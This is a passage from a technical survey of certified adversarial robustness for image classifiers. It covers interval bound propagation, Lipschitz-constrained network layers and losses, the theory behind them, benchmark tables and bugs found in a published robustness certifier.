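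The deeper the network, the more tightness training has to restore and the more it must constrain the weights. Mao and colleagues proved that interval training tends to increase tightness in linear networks. Under certain conditions on how the two radii change with the weights, a small gradient step on the extra loss caused by the perturbation never reduces tightness, to a first approximation.

Width also has a benefit that partly offsets its drawbacks, because intervals need wider layers than the data alone would require. Image data usually vary along far fewer directions than there are pixels, so a narrow layer can often pass on all the information in an image. A box, however, extends in every direction. Mao and colleagues analyse a linear layer that compresses the input to k values and a second one that reconstructs it. If the data vary along only k directions, the reconstruction can be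 perfect for every image. But when the input has many more than k dimensions, the interval box becomes about 0.64k times as wide, and even the optimal box widens in proportion to √k. For k = 100, the interval box becomes about 64 times as wide and the optimal box about 8 times. A layer as wide as the input could copy it without widening the box.

The experiments agree with this analysis. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and measured the share of training images that intervals could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network should fit the training data better. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that the deeper networks were more strongly regularised. When they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, the certified share kept rising, but by less and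 less. The depth experiment covers only plain IBP at one radius. The usual training recipe was also developed on networks of about seven layers, so a recipe designed for deeper networks might do better.

The next table shows how width affects accuracy on test images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. IBP-R adds an interval-based penalty to adversarial training.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Method | CNN7 | Wider CNN7 | Width |
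|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44%, 93.26% | 97.66%, 93.35% | 4× |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82%, 93.38% | 98.48%, 93.85% | 4× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93%, 55.85% | 68.06%, 56.18% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43%, 60.87% | 80.46%, 62.03% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 79.89%, 63.28% | 2× |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35%, 34.17% | 47.83%, 33.98% | 2× |
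| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78%, 34.12% | 51.56%, 34.95% | 2× |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33%, 19.46% | 25.40%, 19.92% | 2× |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63%, 21.21% | 28.97%, 21.36% | 2× |

Extra width raised certified accuracy in eight of nine comparisons by Mao and colleagues, and in two more on MNIST at 0.1. Accuracy fell slightly in the ninth, IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although they write that it rose in every setting. Most of the gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds, but ten gains in eleven comparisons would be unlikely by chance.

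Mao and colleagues point out that the gains are similar in size to several years of progress in training methods on MNIST. But tuning can help just as much. With better settings, the CTBENCH benchmark reached 63.61% for SABR at 2/255 with the standard CNN7, compared with 63.28% for the doubled network here. Width also recovers little of the lost clean accuracy. The largest gain in the table is two points, for IBP-R, and the others are all below one.

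Widening a network helps much more when it starts out small. For a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP at radius 0.1, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% and clean accuracy from 85.7% to 90.3%. The wider network's bounds were slightly looser, with tightness falling from 0.87 to 0.80.

### How tight the bounds need to be

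Mao and colleagues compared training methods by measuring tightness in a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.124 | 51.4% |
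| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. Certified accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with tightness. IBP-R certified more images than SABR at 2/255 (62.0% vs. 57.7%) but fewer at 8/255 (27.9% vs. 31.2%). When Mao and colleagues varied the radius more finely on a smaller network, the extra tightness from interval training lowered certified accuracy at radii below about 0.005 and raised it at radii above about 0.01. The radius 2/255 (0.008) is between these values, and 8/255 (0.031) is well above them.

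In SABR, tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box the intervals cover, and much less on the radius of the full ball. This helps explain why SABR loses less clean accuracy than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, shrinking the box from the full ball to 0.4 of its radius cut tightness below 0.5, while both clean and certified accuracy rose. STAPS showed a similar but weaker effect when the attack covered more of its layers.

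In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues extended the comparison to all six of their certified training methods. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all the networks were much tighter and there was no clear relationship: networks of similar tightness could differ in certified accuracy, and the loosest was not always the best. Mao and colleagues conclude that reducing regularisation helps at small radii but can hurt at large ones. The evidence for large radii is weaker, because the methods' certified accuracies there are so close that a pattern would be hard to see.

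### Unstable and inactive neurons

The best networks at small radii are provable despite their loose interval bounds, partly because few of their neurons are unstable. Mao and colleagues estimated the number of unstable neurons by applying 50 random changes to each image and counting the neurons that switched on or off. This gives a lower limit, because other changes might switch more neurons. Interval bounds give an upper limit. The table shows both limits for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, along with the share of test images that each kind of verifier certified.

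| Training method | Unstable neurons | Certified, intervals | Certified, linear bounds | Certified, branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

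At least 96% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons never switch within the ball, so the network is close to linear there. Yet intervals certify fewer than 1% of images. With so few unstable neurons, much of the looseness must come from paths with opposite signs through stable neurons, because interval arithmetic misses the cancellation between them. Linear bounds account for this cancellation and certify 23% of images. The remaining looseness comes from how they treat the unstable neurons, and branch and bound can split on these because there are relatively few of them.

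Having few unstable neurons also makes the loss smoother within the ball, so attacks can find its high points more easily. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is why a single-step attack works almost as well as a longer one in certified training. Adversarial training also reduces the number of unstable neurons, but by less. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as a network trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial method.

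Many stable neurons are off. In ordinarily trained networks, a clean image activates 43% of neurons on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. Interval training turns more neurons off, which Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent. In CTBENCH's MNIST results at 0.1, however, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but had higher clean and certified accuracy. At 0.3, where IBP loses more clean accuracy, they kept more neurons active than IBP did.

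Mao and colleagues infer that a good method keeps as many neurons active as the task needs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. That may be one reason the certified methods all do so poorly at 8/255. The measurements do not show whether the inactive neurons cause the low accuracy or are just another effect of strong regularisation. An experiment to test this would have to keep neurons active without loosening the bounds.

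### What the theorems allow

Theory might show whether interval bounds make the loss of accuracy unavoidable. The most encouraging result is Baader and colleagues' theorem that every continuous function can be closely approximated by a ReLU network with nearly exact interval bounds. They point out that if training fails to find a network that is both accurate and certifiable, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. The theorem also covers any relaxation at least as precise as intervals.

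The proof builds the network explicitly by cutting the function's range into thin horizontal slices and giving each slice a subnetwork that outputs 0 where the function is well below the slice and 1 where it is well above. Each subnetwork is a sum of "bumps", capped at 1. A bump equals 1 on one box of a fine grid and drops to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. The bounds that interval arithmetic gives for a subnetwork's output always stay between 0 and 1, so the error from one slice is at most the slice's height. Only four slices can add to the error, two near the function's true minimum on the input box and two near its maximum.

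This construction is far too large to use for images, because it may need a separate bump for every grid box on which the function is high enough. Even a grid that splits the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values in two has 2³⁰⁷² boxes, which is more than 10⁹²⁴. A much smaller network might exist.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove two results in the opposite direction. One concerns ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and a dataset of points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. The network's output must equal the label at each point, and interval arithmetic must prove that the output has the correct sign everywhere within distance α of the point. For any α above 0 and up to 1, no such network can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where ⌈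 ⌉ means rounding up.

For α = 0.5, the limit is reached at nine points. For α = 0.1, it is reached at 25, although each interval is only 0.2 wide and the gaps between them are 1.8. On a line, each hidden neuron contributes a function that is flat on one side of some point and sloped on the other. The difficulty is that a neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for every larger x. The output must rise and fall between the points, so the slopes must largely cancel, but the interval calculation adds their absolute values. With enough points, the total is too large at one end of the line for the proof to succeed.

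By the other theorem, no feed-forward ReLU network of any depth or shape can be "completely provably robust" with interval analysis on a certain one-dimensional dataset of only three points. Complete provability is a very strict requirement because interval arithmetic must certify the network on every interval strictly inside the region around each point, however close that interval comes to the region's edge. Mirman and colleagues illustrate the theorem with regions that touch, from −3 to −1, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3. They also prove that a network with one hidden layer can always classify such data robustly if its robustness does not have to be provable with intervals.

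The two groups of results are compatible because they allow different amounts of error. Where two regions with different labels touch, the output has to pass through zero, so a proof for an interval that almost reaches the edge has almost no room for error. The approximation theorem allows an error that can be arbitrarily small but not zero. If there are gaps between the regions, one can choose a function that stays well away from zero inside each region, and the theorem then shows that there is a network that intervals can certify. This also covers the alternating points whenever α is below 1, but the network needs more than one hidden layer. According to Mirman and colleagues, later work showed that two hidden layers are enough to approximate functions in this way, and that converting an arbitrary network into a form that intervals can analyse is NP-hard.

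Mirman and colleagues prove that interval bounds can rule out simple, truly robust solutions, which fits the sign restriction on tight linear networks. They also say that their theorems explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but this goes beyond what they prove. Image classifiers need proofs at a fixed radius, and the regions around images of different classes do not touch when the images are more than twice that radius apart. State-of-the-art networks also have several hidden layers.

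Approximation and impossibility results do not show what gradient descent will find. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) provides a guarantee for a very simple case. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons and sorts inputs into two classes. Training changes only the hidden layer's weights, which start as random Gaussian numbers, and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. All input values lie between ε and 1, the inputs are not too close to zero, and no two inputs can become multiples of each other even after perturbation. If ε is small enough and m is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ training reaches a network on which intervals certify every training example.

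The catch is how small ε must be. For n examples with d input values each, the theorem requires ε to be at most on the order of

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n³)

and also below a second limit. Here λ₀ is a positive number that depends on the data and measures how distinct the examples look to the network at the start of training. For 10,000 MNIST images, the denominator is about 2 × 10¹⁹, so the guarantee covers only radii far too small to matter in practice. The inequalities in the proof in fact seem to require n⁴ instead of n³. They also show that the required width grows without limit as ε approaches the largest allowed value, although the printed theorem has a plus sign where the proof has a minus sign. Above that value, the theorem guarantees nothing at any width.

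Wang and colleagues trained such networks to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 5 apart. At ε = 0.04, the training error under interval bounds stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, the trained networks did no better than random guessing, with an error near 50%. But they kept ε fixed, without the gradual increase that IBP normally needs. With a gradual increase, the deeper convolutional networks of 2018 were certifiably robust on about 97% of test images at radius 0.1, on all ten digits. So in this case the architecture and the schedule mattered much more than width.

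### Downscaled ImageNet

A larger dataset strains a network's capacity more. Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with meaningful certificates on ImageNet, using all 1,000 classes but shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. At ℓ∞ radius 1/255, they used WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with 8 million weights and 1.8 million hidden neurons. It has about eight times as many neurons as their largest CIFAR-10 network, but only half as many weights. A complete verifier was too slow for a network this large, so they certified it with intervals alone. The last row of the table shows the later MTL-IBP result of De Palma and colleagues, who used CNN7 and branch and bound.

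| Training method | Network | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-10-10 | 51.16% | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | WideResNet-10-10 | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| IBP | WideResNet-10-10 | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |
| MTL-IBP | CNN7 | 20.15% | – | 12.13% |

A certified accuracy of 6.13% is far above the 0.1% that always guessing the same class would give. But on the same architecture, IBP loses more than two thirds of the clean accuracy of ordinary training, while adversarial training loses less than three percentage points, so almost all of IBP's loss comes from making robustness provable.

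MTL-IBP doubled the certified accuracy, and a better verifier alone can't explain the gain. Attacks succeeded against all but 9.12% of images on the 2018 network, so no verifier could have certified more than 9.12%. Clean accuracy also rose by four points, using a network without skip connections. The teacher in CC-Dist also raises both certified and clean accuracy on this dataset.

Skip connections, which define a residual network, also make interval bounds looser. They add a layer's input x to the output g(x) of later layers. Interval arithmetic treats x and g(x) as independent, although g(x) depends on x. If g(x) = −0.5x, the sum is 0.5x. When x has a radius of 1, the true radius of the sum is 0.5, but intervals give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Training can produce weights that avoid such cancellations, but this constrains the weights further. The ImageNet results don't show how much this looseness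 matters, because the two certified networks also differ in their training loss, verifier and number of weights.

The computation in each training step is not the main obstacle for the simpler methods either. Mao and colleagues estimate that an IBP step takes twice as long as an ordinary one, whatever the number of classes. With M attack steps, SABR and MTL-IBP take M + 2 times as long, so MTL-IBP with a single-step attack takes three times as long. The time for a TAPS step grows with the number of classes because TAPS runs a separate attack for each one. If the layers after its split take a tenth of the network's running time and each attack has eight steps, a training step with 1,000 classes would take about 900 times as long as an ordinary one.

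Results on Tiny ImageNet suggest that better verifiers would not help much either. In CTBENCH, training with MTL-IBP took about 42 hours on one GPU, while certifying the network took less than an hour and a half. The verifier proved robustness for 27.73% of test images, and attacks failed on 28.49%, so even a perfect verifier would have added less than one percentage point. Adversarial training with the same architecture is more accurate on both clean and attacked images, which shows that the architecture can represent a better classifier than certified training finds.

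## Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant: layers and losses

Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant don't need the separate verifier that interval training requires for the final proof, because the margin at any input directly gives a certified radius. Most such networks are certified against ℓ2 changes. Versions for ℓ∞ changes need a quite different kind of neuron.

### From a margin to a radius

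Suppose that a network's list of scores F has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

The most efficient way to shrink the margin over a rival class is to lower the correct score by some amount a and raise the rival's by the same amount. The margin then falls by 2a, while the list of scores moves a distance of √(a² + a²) = a√2. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 for each unit that the scores move, and by at most L√2 for each unit that the input moves. A margin of M guarantees

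certified radius = M / (L√2)

With L = 1 and M = 0.3, the radius is 0.212. Papers on CIFAR-10 usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. An image with this margin is certified at the first radius but not at the other two, which require margins of about 0.4 and 0.6.

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but its answer changes at a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network (one with L = 1) has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.24.

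Certification is also fast. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second. Randomized smoothing, which limits the Lipschitz constant by adding noise, took more than ten hours.

### Why multiplying layer constants usually fails

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. ReLU has a constant of 1. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

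In ordinary networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms is far too large to be a useful bound on the Lipschitz constant, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is over a million.

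An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, avoids this problem. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of these constants over a stack of orthogonal layers is also 1, and if there are no activations between the layers, this is the stack's exact Lipschitz constant at any depth.

Training can also make the product a tighter bound without exact orthogonality. Leino and colleagues included the product in the training loss, which made it several orders of magnitude smaller than in ordinary networks. They then searched for inputs where the scores change quickly. The fastest rate they found was 83% of the bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny ImageNet. They estimate that using the CIFAR-10 rate in place of the bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%.

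Leino and colleagues prove that using a single Lipschitz constant for all inputs need not limit what a classifier can certify, even though a network can be steep in one place and nearly flat in another. If a classifier is provably robust at radius ε on a finite set of points, any two points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. A function that measures the distance to the surface midway between the two labels rises at the same rate everywhere and certifies the same points. The theorem does not show that training will find such a function, or that the product of layer constants will tightly bound its Lipschitz constant when it does.

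### Penalties, parameterisations and optimisers

The simplest way to keep a weight matrix W close to orthogonal is to add a penalty to the loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty changes each of the matrix's stretch factors from s to s(3 − s²)/2. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But it is practical to take just a few such steps after each weight update, so the matrices are only roughly orthogonal, and a certificate still requires a separate upper bound on their norms.

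A parameterisation makes violations impossible. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses a matrix W computed from θ by a formula that keeps the spectral norm at or below 1. The Cayley transform first forms A = θ − θᵀ, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal, and then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The matrix W is always orthogonal. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees.

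SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) starts from the same A but uses the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … The full series is orthogonal, but SOC must cut it off after finitely many terms. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, cite earlier work showing that the result can exceed the 1-Lipschitz limit, which would invalidate the certificates. They saw a similar failure in LOT, another orthogonal layer, which uses an iterative approximation. Their BRO layer needs no approximation. It computes W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses the part of a vector in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged.

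AOL, the almost-orthogonal layer, settles for a norm of at most 1:

W = θD^(−1/2)

D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), these sums are 2 and 3, and W stretches its two main directions by factors of 1 and 0.41. The second factor is small because the columns of θ overlap. If the columns were at right angles, AOL would only rescale each to length 1, and W would be orthogonal. Overlap therefore weakens the signal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, and this weakening may be the reason. SLL puts a similar rescaling into a residual layer, x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b), which subtracts a limited correction from its input.

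Making each small filter orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Cayley and BRO layers therefore first apply a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency. They then apply their formula for producing orthogonal matrices to each one.

Another way to keep W orthogonal is to change the optimiser rather than the layer. An ordinary gradient step takes W off the set of orthogonal matrices. A manifold optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from this set, builds an antisymmetric matrix B from the rest, and multiplies W by exp(−ηB), where η is the learning rate. Because W and exp(−ηB) are both orthogonal, their product is too, apart from rounding errors. LipNeXt uses this approach to train much larger networks.

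The type of layer seems to have a fairly small effect. Lai and colleagues compared seven types using the same architecture, loss and additional generated images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.2% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 52.2% to 54.5%. BRO was best on both measures. LOT had the lowest certified accuracy, but it uses so much memory that its network had only two LOT layers, while the BRO network had twelve BRO layers.

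### Activations that keep the gradient's length

An orthogonal layer preserves the length of the gradient passed back through it during training, but a ReLU sets the entries for inactive neurons to zero. If half the neurons are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them, each ReLU layer shortens it by a factor of √2, and ten layers shorten it by a factor of 32. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but the Lipschitz limit rules this out.

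The same loss of length weakens the certificate. The certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the margin falls at the maximum rate the Lipschitz constant allows all the way to the boundary. If the margin falls more slowly, the certificate underestimates the distance.

The absolute value of a number x illustrates how ReLU and MinMax differ when each layer's spectral norm is limited to 1. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two layers then has a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 leaves |x|/2, which changes at only half the permitted rate. MinMax takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. If the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MinMax turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns exactly |x|, with both layers at norm 1.

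GroupSort generalises MinMax by sorting larger groups of neurons. Sorting only rearranges values, so it loses no gradient. Leino and colleagues found that MinMax gave substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU. However, Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The skip connections in layers such as SLL therefore make up for what ReLU loses.

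### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has valid but useless certificates, so the loss has to reward larger margins. Ordinary cross-entropy does this poorly because it rewards an increase in margin almost as much for an image far beyond a radius of 72/255 as for one that falls short of it. With two classes, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(M)) as the margin M grows, which is 0.43 at a margin of 0.3 and 0.31 at a margin of 0.8.

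The hinge loss aims at a chosen radius ε:

max(0, L√2·ε − M)

The hinge loss has a gradient of constant size until the image is certified at ε, and zero gradient after that. Offset cross-entropy is a smoother version. It subtracts an offset m from the correct class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t. A natural offset is L√2·ε, the margin needed at radius ε. At low temperatures, this loss behaves almost like the hinge loss, while at high temperatures it keeps enlarging margins that have already passed the target. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii and lower clean accuracy.

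GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, turns certification into classification by adding an extra class that means "not certified". If y is the class with the highest score, the extra class's score is

the largest value of F_j + ε·L_yj over all rivals j

where L_yj bounds how fast the gap between y and j can change. This is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes. If y still scores higher than the extra class, no rival can overtake it within radius ε. Suppose the top two scores are 0.5 and 0.2 and the gap changes at a rate of at most √2. At 36/255, the extra class scores 0.40 and the image is certified. At 72/255, it scores 0.60 and wins.

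GloRo trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list of classes, and the extra class is never the correct label. Training can reduce this loss by raising the margin or by reducing the layers' norms. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, GloRo certified 58% of images, about seven percentage points more than the best earlier deterministic method. It needed at most 50% more memory than ordinary training.

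EMMA, a later loss from some of the same researchers, gives each rival class its own offset and adjusts the offsets for every image. Brau and colleagues describe this as requiring a large radius only against the rival class that is close.

BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, uses a logit annealing loss. If p is the probability of the correct class after the offset and temperature, the loss is

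−T · (1 − p)^β · log p

where T is the temperature. Without the factor (1 − p)^β, this is offset cross-entropy. The factor reduces the loss on images that already have a large margin. The table compares the pull of these losses for an invented case with two classes, L = 1 and a target radius of 72/255.

| Loss | Pull at margin 0.3 | Pull at margin 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.43 | 0.31 |
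| Hinge | 1 | 0 |
| Offset 0.4, temperature 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Offset 0.4, temperature 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Logit annealing, same offset, temperature 1, β = 2 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Lai and colleagues justify the annealing with a bound from learning theory. The smaller a network's Lipschitz constant, the less flexibly it can fit data, so it cannot have large margins on every image at once. An earlier loss had rewarded larger margins without limit. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, that loss gave a median certified radius of 0.275, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy, but it also spread the radii more widely. Logit annealing reached 0.284 with much less spread. The benefit is less clear on CIFAR-10, where annealing raised the larger BRONet's clean accuracy from 81.0% to 81.6% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

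### How the loss sets the trade-off

The published CIFAR-10 results fall into two groups, depending on how quickly certified accuracy drops as the radius grows. None of these networks used generated images.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
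| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet with logit annealing | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

LiResNet, a residual network trained with EMMA, is 9.4 points more accurate than AOL on clean images. Their certified accuracy is level at a radius of 72/255, and AOL's is 6.1 points higher at 108/255. Neither is better overall, because AOL's larger margins come with lower clean accuracy.

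The networks also differ in their layers, size and architecture, but the seven-layer comparison suggests that the layers are not the cause. In the table above, SLL loses 26 points between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 108/255, while LiResNet loses 38. When Lai and colleagues put SLL layers into LiResNet and trained both versions with logit annealing, each lost about 32 points. That test held the architecture and data constant as well as the loss, so it does not completely isolate the effect of the loss. But the offset and temperature are the most likely explanation because they act directly on the margins.

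### Counterparts for ℓ∞ changes

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.95/255. AOL certifies 49.0% of images at that ℓ2 radius, while the best interval-based ReLU networks certify about 65% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Good ℓ∞ certificates therefore need a network that limits the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant directly. For a margin M and Lipschitz constant L, the certified radius is then M/(2L), because each unit of change in the input can lower the correct score by L and raise a rival score by L.

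The ℓ2 recipe does not work for the ℓ∞ norm, in which a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses simple logical functions to show how severe this limit is. Consider the OR of d inputs, which is 1 if any input is 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier can separate the two classes with a certified radius of 1/2. A linear score has to divide a total weight of at most 1 among d inputs, so at least one input has a weight of 1/d or less, and switching it on changes the score by at most 1/d. The paper proves that adding layers and elementwise activations such as ReLU does not help. For OR, AND and every other non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, there is a dataset on which no such network can achieve a certified radius above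 1/(2d). With MNIST's 784 pixels, that is about 0.0006.

The maximum of the inputs solves the OR problem, since it is 1-Lipschitz and changes by 1 when any one input switches on. But the same networks can't approximate it. For some inputs between 0 and 1, their error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d), which is hardly better than always answering 1/2.

ℓ∞-distance nets replace the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

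output = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

The neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its stored value in w, plus a bias b. Whatever w is, the output cannot change by more than the largest change in any input, so training needs no constraint on the weights. With w = 0 and b = 0, a single neuron computes the OR of its binary inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers of such neurons can represent every Boolean function, whereas for some of these functions MinMax networks need a depth that grows with d, the number of inputs.

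SortNet generalises the ℓ∞-distance neuron. It shifts each input by a learned amount, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and adds them with weights proportional to 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, where ρ is at least 0 and below 1. With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts, which gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. Sorting is slow, so training uses a random estimate that drops each value with probability ρ and takes the largest one left. The i-th largest value is taken with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), which is its weight, so the estimate is correct on average.

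*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* sets SortNet beside interval-trained ReLU networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SortNet | IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46%, 93.40% | 98.54%, 93.80% | 98.85%, 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72%, 56.94% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 79.21%, 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84%, 40.39% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 53.69%, 35.84% |
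| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69%, 18.18% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 40.06%, 28.19% |

SortNet leads by more than four points at 8/255, but at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet it does about as well as plain IBP and far worse than AD-CERT.

Nobody seems to have tested the reason directly, but the clean accuracies narrow it down. On Tiny ImageNet, SortNet classifies fewer clean images correctly than AD-CERT certifies, so its problem is fitting the data, and even a perfect verifier could not close the gap. SortNet's Lipschitz limit applies to every input and every layer, however small the target radius. AD-CERT can relax its interval constraint at small radii, but at 8/255 it needs tight interval bounds, which restrict the signs of the weights. SortNet has no such restriction, which may be why it does better at that radius.

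### Bugs and rounding errors in certifiers

A Lipschitz certificate also depends on the program that computes the constant. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code, including a bug in the computation of layer norms. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged. GloRo's code eventually computed tiny Lipschitz constants and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

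The second bug made the code certify any input with equal scores for all classes, whatever the radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third bug came from rounding, which produced Lipschitz constants of 0 for networks with very small weights.

A more basic problem comes from the power method, which GloRo uses to compute spectral norms. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix M stretches most, and then measures the stretch. This estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

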